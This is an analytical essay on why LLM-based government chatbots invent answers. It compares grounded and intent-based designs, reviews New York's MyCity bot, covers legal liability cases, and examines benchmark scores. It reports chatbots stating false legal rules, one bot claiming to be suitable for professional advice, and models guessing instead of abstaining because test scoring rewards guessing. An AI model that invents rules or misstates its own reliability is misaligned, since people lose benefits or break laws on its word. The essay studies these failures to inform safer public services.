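# Hallucination in government chatbots: the cost of invented answers, and how grounded and intent-based designs try to prevent them

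## How government chatbots produce answers, and why language models invent facts

A government chatbot is a program on a public body's website or app that answers people's questions in ordinary language. Many of these questions concern the person's own case, such as whether they qualify for a payment, how much tax they owe, or which visa they need. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "citizen query" for a question about how government rules, guidance or services apply to the person asking. People once took these questions to advice bureaus and telephone lines, and from the 2000s to search engines and government websites. Now they also ask chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It can state a nonexistent rule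 as fluently as a real one. This is usually called hallucination, which means presenting as fact a statement that is false or that the supplied source does not support.

In an invented example, the region of Northshire pays a Home Heating Grant of £300 a year to households with an income below £20,000. The income limit rose from £18,500 on 1 April. Households with more than £10,000 in savings get nothing. Neighbouring Southshire has a grant with the same name but an income limit of £23,000. In May a Northshire resident types: "We live on £19,200 a year. Can we get the heating grant?" The right answer is yes, if the household has no more than £10,000 in savings.

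### Four designs, one question

The simplest design is free generation, which passes the question directly to an LLM. The model writes from patterns it learned in training, without consulting any documents. It will respond to almost any question, however it is phrased, and can adjust its wording for someone who reads little English. For the heating grant, it may give a limit of £20,000, £18,500 or £23,000, and nothing in the answer shows which of these applies in Northshire.

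In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches the official content for passages about the heating grant, then gives them to the model with the question and tells it to answer only from them. Restricting answers to verified sources is called grounding. If the search returns the current Northshire page, the model's input contains both the £20,000 limit and the savings rule. But the model still composes the sentences. In *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report for the US research organisation MITRE, Stanley and Lettie (2024) warn that the model may mischaracterise the documents or make up information that conflicts with them.

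The builders of an intent-based chatbot define categories of request, or intents, such as "check heating grant eligibility", and staff write an answer for each one in advance. The program matches the incoming question to an intent and displays the prewritten answer, without composing any text itself. Our resident sees the same paragraph as everyone else who asks about eligibility, and it mentions savings only if staff included them. The program doesn't take her £19,200 into account, so she has to compare it with the limit herself. A question that nobody foresaw, such as one about a lodger's rent, gets no answer or the wrong paragraph.

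Some services mix these methods. Stanley and Lettie describe an approach that uses preapproved responses for specific high-stakes questions and an LLM for the rest. Northshire could show fixed text on eligibility and amounts, and use a model with RAG to explain how to fill in the form. The sorting step matters a great deal, because any eligibility question it misses goes to the model.

### From predicting text to stating false rules

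To write an answer, an LLM takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Suppose the text so far is "The income limit for the Home Heating Grant is £". The model might assign a probability of 45% to 18,500, 30% to 20,000 and 10% to 23,000, with the rest spread over other sums. No step in the loop looks up the rule, and the sentence reads equally well whichever sum the model produces.

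The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, in which a developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Huang, Yu and colleagues describe the result as a completion machine in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). Developers usually turn it into an assistant by training it on pairs of instructions and good responses, and then on people's preferences between answers. Both stages change what the model tends to write and reduce some kinds of falsehood, but neither adds a step that checks whether a sentence is true.

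That explains how a model can produce a falsehood. It does not yet explain why models spell almost perfectly and still get dates and amounts wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, answer this by comparing the writing of statements with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and false. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Feed this sorter a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random plausible falsehoods, and its mistakes put a floor under the model's own error rate:

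$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of statements that the sorter gets wrong (the initials stand for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible-sounding valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is close to zero, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A pretrained model's rate of false output is therefore at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting valid statements from false ones.

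Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, and fails where there is none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of pet photographs. A program can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no program could learn to label them with the pet's birthday. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models make few mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear often in the text. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

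The proof assumes error-free training text, so it gives a minimum error rate, which the mistakes in real text should raise. But it covers only a model straight after pretraining, in a simplified world where facts are random and independent of one another. Repetition does not guarantee accuracy either. Models became notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though such references appear in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that the cause may be the form of storage, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. A model is more likely to get a benefit limit right if a thousand web pages repeat it than if it is obscure, but a public body could not rely on the answer for that reason alone.

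### Why models guess

Later training could in principle teach a model to write "I don't know" when it gives no answer a high probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that this seldom happens because developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

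Take the heating grant again, and suppose that the model's best guess at the limit has a 45% chance of being right. On such a test a guess earns 0.45 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing would still win if the chance were 1%. Now let the test deduct L points for a wrong answer. With p as the chance of being right, a guess earns on average

$$p - (1 - p)L$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The model should then guess only above that threshold.

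| Points deducted for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Average score of a guess at 45% | Average score of a guess at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −4.50 | −1.00 |

(The 2025 paper prints a deduction of 2 for the 75% threshold. Its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

Real scores show the same effect. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy. But if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one scores −4.

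The *Nature* version adds an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. According to the published scores, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but also its right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the researchers included the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models. Without it, when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 points or more, all four scored below zero, which is the score a program would get by always answering "I don't know".

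I find the arithmetic hard to dispute.

The causal claim behind it is less certain. Nobody has yet shown that changing how the main tests are scored changes how often the next generation of models hallucinates, and OpenAI itself writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Models also differ widely under similar incentives. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers gave 57 models the names of 200 bacteria that do not exist and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". Overall, the models made up an answer 33.6% of the time, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. A buyer therefore has some control over how often a chatbot invents answers, because it can choose the model.

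Language models rarely decline to answer questions about government. Majithia and colleagues put questions drawn from gov.uk, the UK government's website, to 11 models without giving them any documents. No model declined more than 1.6% of the questions, whether or not it first saw a few sample answers. A low rate is not a fault in itself, since every question had an answer on gov.uk. But the models also made, on average, between 5 and 17 more separate claims per answer than the reference answers did. Many of those claims may well be true, but each one is another chance to misstate a rule.

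Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable, and the answer directly affects the choice of design. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, sets out a theorem that for any computable LLM there is some set of correct answers on which it will err, however long it is trained. Kalai and colleagues reply that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by storing a fixed list of questions and answers and having it output "I don't know" to everything else. The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes exactly one correct output for each question, so declining to answer counts as an error, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. A system can therefore avoid false statements by answering fewer questions, even though it cannot answer every question correctly.

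Their imaginary system is very nearly an intent-based chatbot. It is safe only if the stored answers are true and the program matches each question to the right one. A chatbot that uses RAG can still invent answers. Kalai and colleagues note that search reduces hallucination, but that guessing is still rewarded when the search finds no clear answer.

### Why government rules are hard for a model's memory

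Unlike a birthday, the limit for the heating grant can change, and it did on 1 April. A model's training text stops at a fixed date, called the knowledge cutoff, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use* lists among the basic features of LLMs. If the cutoff falls in February, the training text contains only the old limit of £18,500. If it falls a few weeks after the change, the text still contains years of news stories, forum posts and advice pages with the old figure and only a few weeks' worth with the new one. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text will then tend to favour the old figure.

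The question is also hard to answer because the resident did not say where she lives, and Northshire and Southshire use the same name for different schemes. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory because nobody can tell from the question and answer alone whether the answer is wrong. A chatbot on Northshire's own site could supply the missing location, but a general-purpose chatbot would have to ask for it.

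A chatbot that answers from a gov.uk page also has to work out which conditions apply to the person asking. One page can hold many statements of the form "if you are under 18, you must", each aimed at different readers. Majithia and colleagues chose not to grade answers against whole pages, partly because the grader would need to be a sophisticated model to work out which conditions applied. They used short reference answers instead.

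These difficulties multiply. If the grant had separate limits for three sizes of household, two regions would have published 30 figures over five years, of which six would be in force. Many of the 30 would appear in only a handful of documents, making them more like birthdays than capital cities. But as Majithia and colleagues point out, each government fact has a single authoritative source. An operator can therefore look up the right answer, which makes grounding possible.

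### Five kinds of error

Researchers usually divide hallucinations into two types. Huang and colleagues describe an older scheme in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. Their own scheme separates answers that conflict with real-world facts from answers that are unfaithful to the user's instructions or the supplied text. A finer division is more useful to someone who runs a public service, because different types need different fixes.

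An invention is a statement with no basis in any source. For example, the chatbot tells the resident to enclose a boiler inspection certificate, which neither Northshire nor anywhere else requires. She may pay for an inspection or give up.

A chatbot contradicts its source when the search finds the right passage but the answer departs from it. For example, the page in the model's input rules out households with more than £10,000 in savings, but the chatbot writes that savings do not count. Better search will not help, because the error occurs when the model writes the answer.

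An outdated fact is one that used to be true. The chatbot gives the old limit of £18,500 and tells the resident that she earns too much, so she never applies and loses £300. All four designs can make this error. A RAG system that retrieves last year's page will accurately repeat the outdated information, and an intent-based chatbot will display last year's paragraph until somebody rewrites it.

A wrong-jurisdiction error gives a rule that is true in another place. The chatbot tells the resident that the limit is £23,000 and that she qualifies, which may well be correct by luck. The error can harm her later if her household's income rises to £21,000, above the limit where she lives, and she keeps claiming. A test that checked only whether the chatbot correctly said she qualified would have passed this answer.

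Omission errors are the hardest kind to catch. The answer's statements are true, but it leaves out a condition, threshold or exception that changes what the citizen should do. For example, a chatbot might answer, "The income limit is £20,000, and your income is below it. You can apply online." Every statement is accurate, but the answer omits the savings limit, so a household whose £14,000 in savings exceeds it will apply and be refused. Cossio counts the omission of crucial details as a form of intrinsic hallucination. Omissions need separate treatment because checking each statement in the answer against the source will not reveal them. Catching them also requires checking that the answer includes the relevant conditions from the source. Even a score meant to reward completeness can fail to detect an omission. Majithia and colleagues' score counts how many of an answer's claims the reference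 supports, up to the number of facts in the reference, so a wordy answer could get full marks for coverage without mentioning savings.

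## Working out what a wrong official answer costs

### New York's MyCity chatbot

For more than two years, New York City ran a chatbot that gave business owners false information about the city's laws. Mayor Eric Adams launched it on 16 October 2023, although the city's comptroller, who audits its agencies, later dated the launch to September. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was part of MyCity, a portal intended to offer all city services in one place. According to the city's press release for the launch, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), owners would get "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including advice on how to avoid fines.

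According to New York City's *Transcript* (2023) of the event, Adams told reporters that a chatbot that searched the whole internet would return misinformation, so the city had limited this one to information it knew to be accurate. This is the basic argument for grounding. The magazine Government Technology reported that the sources came from a single department, Small Business Services.

In March 2024 The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, and THE CITY, a local news site, published an investigation of New York City's chatbot, which The Markup reposted as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). Reporters asked whether landlords must accept Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy for people on low incomes, and the bot answered no. New York forbids landlords to reject tenants because of where their income comes from, with a narrow exception for small buildings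 where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. One reporter did get the right answer at some point, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one.

The bot also answered that a restaurant could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and that employers could take their workers' tips. Employers cannot take tips, though they may sometimes count them towards the minimum wage. Rosalind Black, who directs housing work at the charity Legal Services NYC, ran her own test, and the bot answered that landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent. Both statements are false for large numbers of New York homes. The reporters found similar errors in other languages.

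Outsiders could not tell what caused each error. The search may have missed the right page, or the model may have had the page and not followed it. The department's pages may also never have covered the point, so the model guessed. That seems plausible for housing vouchers, since the department serves small businesses.

Adams kept the bot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024) reports that the bot's page now described it as a "beta product" and carried a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The Associated Press tried the bot the next day, and Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that it suggested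 an employer could lawfully fire a worker who complained of sexual harassment, and a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites.

Over the following two years the city improved some answers, narrowed the range of questions the bot would take, and added material from 311, its general enquiry line. Narrowing the range caused new errors. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) describes a bot that turned away questions about rubbish collection and business licences on the grounds that it only covered city government. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" got no useful reply, while the same question about a "5 year old kid" got a detailed one. The auditors pointed out that this sensitivity to wording could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second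 language.

The city's technology office told the auditors that the bot was more than 95% accurate, but it had counted only the prompts that its system recorded with a response. When the auditors counted all the questions people asked, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%, depending on the week. The office had also left out answers it rated as having "room for improvement".

The city shut down the bot under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who called it "functionally unusable" while looking for savings in the city budget. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law* says the foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build, and adds that the bot was offline by 4 February 2026. These figures cover only the city's spending, and nobody has worked out what the false answers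 cost the people of New York.

### Why the same error costs more on an official site

A customer who gets bad advice from a shop can go to another shop, but a restaurant owner in Brooklyn can get a licence only from the city, and a family that qualifies for a public benefit can claim it from only one office. If the official chatbot is unreliable, they can look for help elsewhere, but they still have to deal with the same rules and authority.

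People may also be less inclined to check what an official site tells them. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told Offenhartz that people give government "a different level of trust". Some evidence supports him. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the Government Digital Service, which runs the UK government's website, describes inviting 1,000 people to try GOV.UK Chat, an early RAG chatbot. The team observed a few hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions, and judged the answers not accurate enough for the site. Yet some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The team does not say how many, and only 157 people answered its survey, so the finding shows that over-trust happens but not how common it is.

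In a larger study, *When citizens meet the chatbot*, Alishani and Homburg (2025) gave 1,058 people in Estonia short descriptions of encounters with a government chatbot and asked whether they would use it. People who trusted technology and expected the chatbot to be useful were more willing, but trust in government made no detectable difference. The study measured willingness to use a chatbot, while the British team described what people believed once they had started, so the two findings are compatible. The state's name may do little to persuade people to use a chatbot and still make them less sceptical of its answers.

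The harm is also hard to see. If Northshire's chatbot quotes last year's limit for the Home Heating Grant and an eligible household decides not to apply, the council receives neither an application nor a complaint, and its accounts show a saving of £300. The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on MyCity's false answers. User ratings are a poor measure of the harm, because few people leave them and users can only report errors they notice. According to the New York City Comptroller, people asked the bot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but left only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative.

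A wrong answer sometimes harms people who never used the chatbot. A landlord asks whether they must accept housing vouchers, is wrongly told no, and turns away a tenant. An employer asks whether they can take a cut of tips, is wrongly told yes, and the waiters lose part of their pay. The tenants and waiters have less money to absorb the loss than the people who asked, and they have no record of the advice that caused it.

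### How official tools simplified the law before language models

Governments were giving automated legal advice long before they adopted LLMs, and that advice had faults too. Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, surveyed the automated tools of every US federal agency for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how agencies work. They examined two tools in depth. One was Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, which by the service's count had answered more than 35 million inquiries from over 11 million users. The other was the tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant, which takes people through a series of questions and then tells them, for example, whether some income is taxable.

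Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, compared such tools' answers with the underlying law and interviewed the officials who ran them. They found that the tools sometimes presented unsettled law as clear, added the agency's own interpretation, and left out statutory exceptions and requirements. Emma answered some questions too narrowly. The tax tool's simplifications sometimes favoured the taxpayer and sometimes did the opposite. Officials maintained both that the information was correct and that people did not or could not rely on it.

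The second of those beliefs is hard to accept. Most people have no lawyer to compare an official summary with the statute, so the summary binds them in practice whatever its legal status, as Blank and Osofsky argue. In *Simplexity*, a later book chapter, Blank and Osofsky (2025) call this problem "simplexity", which results when a government explains the law in clear and simple terms without pointing out its underlying complexity or changing the law to reduce it.

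Buyers who choose fixed text written by staff may still get omission errors, such as a paragraph on the heating grant that leaves out the savings limit. An LLM adds the risk of invented answers. Blank and Osofsky did not estimate how often the tools misled people, and they credit the tools with giving answers faster than staff could. Officials also thought the tools helped users through complicated rules. A tool that quoted every exception would be accurate, but many people would stop reading.

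### Who bears the loss in law

When a person acts on a wrong official answer, the law can leave the loss with that person or move it to the public body. The outcome often depends on whether the answer wrongly denied or wrongly confirmed that the person was eligible. Suppose the chatbot tells an eligible Northshire household that it earns too much, and the household misses the deadline. Paying the grant late would give the household what the scheme was meant to provide. Now suppose the chatbot quotes Southshire's income limit to a Northshire household on £21,000, which buys a new heater expecting a grant. Northshire's rules do not allow that payment, so a court that ordered it would be overriding them.

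The leading American case concerned a payment that a statute forbade. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, drew a federal disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. Until 1982, he would have lost the pension if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay for two years in a row, but Congress then cut the period to one year. In 1986, when he had the chance to work overtime, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him the old rule and gave him an official 1981 form that stated it. Richmond took the overtime, earned $19,936 and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

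In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an appeal court's order that the government pay Richmond, who had relied on an official's mistaken advice. The majority reasoned that the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorised them, so an official's mistake cannot create a right to money that a statute denies. It added that the law under which people sue the federal government for its employees' wrongs excludes misrepresentation. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, later applied the ruling to a federal employee who had to pay interest after relying on wrong advice. However, official instructions let an agency pay such interest itself if its error had caused the charge and it had authority to spend the money.

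The U.S. Supreme Court also argued, on practical grounds, that liability might produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice", because agencies would say less to protect themselves, and people who could not afford a lawyer would suffer most. The judges were thinking of hundreds of thousands of employees, and no government could stop all of them from making mistakes. The argument is somewhat weaker for a chatbot, because an agency can test a single piece of software before release and correct it for everyone at once. But it still has some force, since a city that had to pay for every wrong answer might well close its chatbot.

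*Richmond* concerns federal money, so it does not itself decide a claim against New York City. The majority also left open whether official advice could ever bind the government in cases that do not involve payment. Congress can also provide a remedy, and has done so for the opposite error. Under a 1989 law, if Social Security staff wrongly tell someone that they do not qualify and the person therefore fails to apply, the agency can treat the application as made on the date of the bad advice or the date the person first qualified, whichever is later.

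English courts apply the doctrine of "legitimate expectation". A public body that makes a clear promise, with no relevant qualification, may have to keep it, or at least consult the person before breaking it. In the *Coughlan* case of 1999, the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that a severely disabled woman could stay in her nursing home for life. But a promise generally cannot oblige a public body to do what a statute forbids. The Northshire household that missed the deadline might have an argument if the council has power to accept late claims. The household on £21,000 would have a much weaker one. Either could complain to an ombudsman, who can recommend compensation.

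The first book of Germany's Social Code gives everyone a right to advice about their rights and duties under the code. The Federal Social Court developed a claim to restoration, the *Herstellungsanspruch*, from this and related duties. If someone loses a benefit because of an authority's bad advice, the authority must put them in the position that correct advice would have produced, for instance by treating a late application as on time. The claim can also apply when the authority gave no advice although the need for it was obvious, so it covers some omission errors. But it extends only to steps that the authority could lawfully take. It could not have undone Richmond's overtime, so he would have had to seek damages for that loss under the separate rules on officials' breaches of duty. Judges in both countries developed these doctrines for letters, forms and conversations with staff, and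 how they apply to a chatbot's answer remains unsettled.

Private companies have less protection. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. When the airline refused his claim, he went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt CA$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

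The tribunal's reasoning does not fully apply to government. It based the airline's duty of care on the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer, which a benefits office does not have with a claimant. The decision also does not establish whether the chatbot used an LLM, because Air Canada gave no evidence about how it worked, but a prewritten answer with the wrong deadline would have cost the customer just as much.

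Kevin Kim, the New York commissioner whose department supplied MyCity's content, mentioned the Air Canada case on a panel in March 2024. "That can't happen to government," he said, in a recording that THE CITY obtained and The Markup quoted. He was talking about the loss of trust, but he also had a point about compensation, though he may not have intended it. Moffatt recovered most of his loss from Air Canada, while Richmond recovered nothing from the government.

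### What a disclaimer can change

New York defended MyCity largely by pointing to its warnings. A spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the site encouraged users to double-check answers against the links provided and not to treat them as professional advice, but The Markup found that the bot often provided no links. The warning also undercut the service's main attraction, since Kim had told owners at the launch that they would never again waste time going from page to page. False answers look like true ones, so an owner who followed the warning would have to do that for every answer.

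Because a warning does not make answers more accurate, it reduces harm only if people who would have acted on a false answer check it first. Users in the British pilot discounted the risk of error, which gives some reason to doubt that people will check, but neither that pilot nor the MyCity case provides a measure of the warning's effect. A public body could measure it cheaply by showing the warning to half the people in a trial and counting how many in each group open the source page before deciding what to do.

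Disclaimers may do more to protect the institution. In England, a notice that answers may be wrong is the kind of qualification that weakens a claim to legitimate expectation. In the United States, the federal government can defeat a claim for money that a statute forbids it to pay, even without a notice. The Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against Air Canada and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. But its decision mentions no warning on the chatbot, so it leaves open whether a prominent one would have changed the outcome.

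Blank and Osofsky recommend disclaimers that tell people how far they can rely on a tool. They would also give people the right to hold the agency to a general statement the tool makes, provided the statement does not depend on the user's own answers and the person reasonably relied on it. People would also be able to cite any of the tool's guidance in defence against a penalty, and download a written record of the exchange.

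That last right would cost little, and it matters a great deal when a chatbot writes a new answer each time. Moffatt won with a screenshot, but a New York landlord who acted on the bot's answer about vouchers and kept no copy could not prove what the answer was, because the next person to ask might get a different one.

### Estimating the cost

A public body can estimate the expected harm from wrong answers before it launches a chatbot. It needs four quantities:

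$$\text{expected loss} = N \times e \times a \times L$$

N is the number of questions in a year, e is the share that the chatbot answers wrongly, a is the share of those wrong answers that people act on, and L is the average loss when they do. Acting on an answer includes giving up, as when an eligible household decides not to apply.

Northshire might run two services on the same chatbot, one for bin collection days and one for the heating grant. The figures here are illustrative. A wrong collection day costs a household £4 in inconvenience and smell. For the grant, suppose half of the errors people act on turn away an eligible household, which loses £300. The other half lead an ineligible household to make a pointless application, which wastes £20 of its time. The average loss is then £160 for each grant error acted on.

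| | Bin collection days | Heating grant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a year (N) | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Share answered wrongly (e) | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong answers a year | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Share acted on (a) | 40% | 40% |
| Average loss (L) | £4 | £160 |
| Expected loss a year | £4,000 | £160,000 |

A single test score of 95% for the chatbot would not show that the grant service's yearly loss is forty times the bin service's. To make the losses equal, Northshire would have to cut the grant service's error rate from 5% to 0.125%, or one wrong answer in 800. Showing fixed text for eligibility questions might be cheaper.

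The share of wrong answers that people act on is the hardest figure to find. If it were between 10% and 80%, the yearly loss from the grant service would be between £40,000 and £320,000. That range is too wide for a budget but narrow enough for setting priorities. Even at 80%, the bin service would cost residents only £8,000, so the grant service deserves the testing effort wherever the true share falls in that range.

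A rougher calculation is possible for MyCity, using some real numbers. At the rate of July and August 2025, people would have asked it about 13,200 questions a year. If the auditors' August range held all year, roughly 960 to 2,000 of those questions would not have received an accurate answer. Some of these failures would have been refusals, which do less damage than false statements. If people again acted on 40% of the failures, an average loss of about $600 to $1,300 would bring the yearly harm to the half million dollars that Mamdani attributed to the bot. An unlawful eviction or dismissal could cost the victim far more than that average, and a wrong answer about composting could cost far less.

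An average can mislead because it hides how losses are distributed. A thousand households that each lose £4 and one family that loses £4,000 produce the same total, but the family may lose its home. The estimate should therefore list the worst plausible outcomes separately. It should also include losses to tenants, employees and others who never asked the question, and the staff time needed to correct mistakes and hear appeals.

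Finally, people who do not use the chatbot will ask someone else, who will also make mistakes. If Northshire's telephone line answered 8% of the same grant questions wrongly, with the same consequences, its errors would cost households £256,000 a year, and moving those households to the chatbot would save them £96,000. If the line's error rate were 2%, the move would cost them £96,000.

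## Finding the baseline: how often general chatbots, staff and older bots are wrong

The error rates of 8% and 2% for Northshire's telephone line are made up, and a real council would have to measure its own. People who do not use an official chatbot may ring the office, ask ChatGPT, or read the AI-written summary at the top of a search page. Researchers and auditors have tested all of these and report error rates from zero to 83%. Much of that range comes from what the testers asked and how strictly they marked the answers.

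### Chatbots answering from memory

Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models without web access on questions from CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions and reference answers published in February 2026. They copied the text of 2,781 gov.uk pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write the questions and answers from it. The questions imitated posts on Reddit and other public forums so that they would sound natural, and each came with an imaginary asker's age, income level and region. The researchers put 7,355 questions to each of seven models and a sample of 500 to the four OpenAI models.

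Software did the grading. A small classifier first set aside refusals. A language model then split each remaining answer into single claims and compared every claim with the facts in the reference answer. If the reference answer has K facts, and the chatbot makes K̂ claims of which S have support in the reference, the score is

$$P = \frac{S}{\hat{K}} \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

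Precision (P) is the share of the chatbot's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall (R) measures coverage and cannot exceed 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R, so it is low if either is low.

Suppose the reference answer on the heating grant contains four facts: the £20,000 income limit, the £10,000 savings limit, the £300 payment and the online form. A chatbot gets the income limit, the payment and the form right, leaves out the savings limit, and adds a deadline, a phone number and a boiler inspection. The reference answer supports three of its six claims, so P is 0.5, R is 0.75 and the score is 0.6. The phone number may well be correct, but it still lowers the score because the grader checks claims only against the reference answer.

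These are the results for six of the eleven models, which answered without first seeing any sample answers:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
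| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The other five models had mean scores between 0.79 and 0.83. Kimi K2 was the only one of the eleven to decline more than 1% of the questions.

The spread of scores matters more to a public body than the averages. ChatGPT 5.2 had the second-highest median but a middling mean, so a minority of very low scores must have pulled the mean down. If 15% of its answers scored zero and the rest scored 0.96, the mean would be 0.82 and the standard deviation 0.34, close to the published figures. Someone who asks a single question cannot tell whether the answer is one of the good ones or one of the failures. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower median but far fewer very low scores, which might suit a benefits office better.

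A mean score of 0.87 does not mean that 87% of the statements were true, and the scores themselves are open to doubt. Because R cannot exceed 1, an answer can score 0.92 only if the grader found support for at least 86% of its claims. Yet Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained, on average, 16.6 more claims than the reference answers. If each reference fact could support only one claim, a reference answer would need about 100 facts to be consistent with both figures, but the average reference answer is only 499 characters long, too short to hold that many. A few very long answers may have raised the average surplus, but that would hardly explain the discrepancy. Either the grader matched many claims to the same fact, or it accepted claims that the reference did not support.

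Majithia and colleagues chose the formula partly to stop a model from raising its score by repeating itself, but the formula as printed does not prevent this. If the reference contained four facts, a chatbot that stated only the £300 payment, four times over, would make four supported claims and score a perfect 1 unless the software merged the repeats. The team checked and found that overlapping claims were rare, so a lenient grader is the more likely explanation.

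The grader was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also being tested. It came third by mean score, ahead of ChatGPT 5.2, and Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. They also report that its grades agreed strongly with people's on a sample of 100 outputs. But the reference answers have faults that a different grader would not fix. In one published example, an imaginary employer under 18 asks for help with paying a tax refund to a member of staff. The reference answer gives a processing time of three weeks, which "can take up to 10 days" if the employer supplies bank details.

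The counts of refusals and claims are more reliable because they do not depend on the fact-checking step. But shorter answers did not score better. When the team first showed the models three sample answers, six of the eleven became less wordy, and five of those six scored lower.

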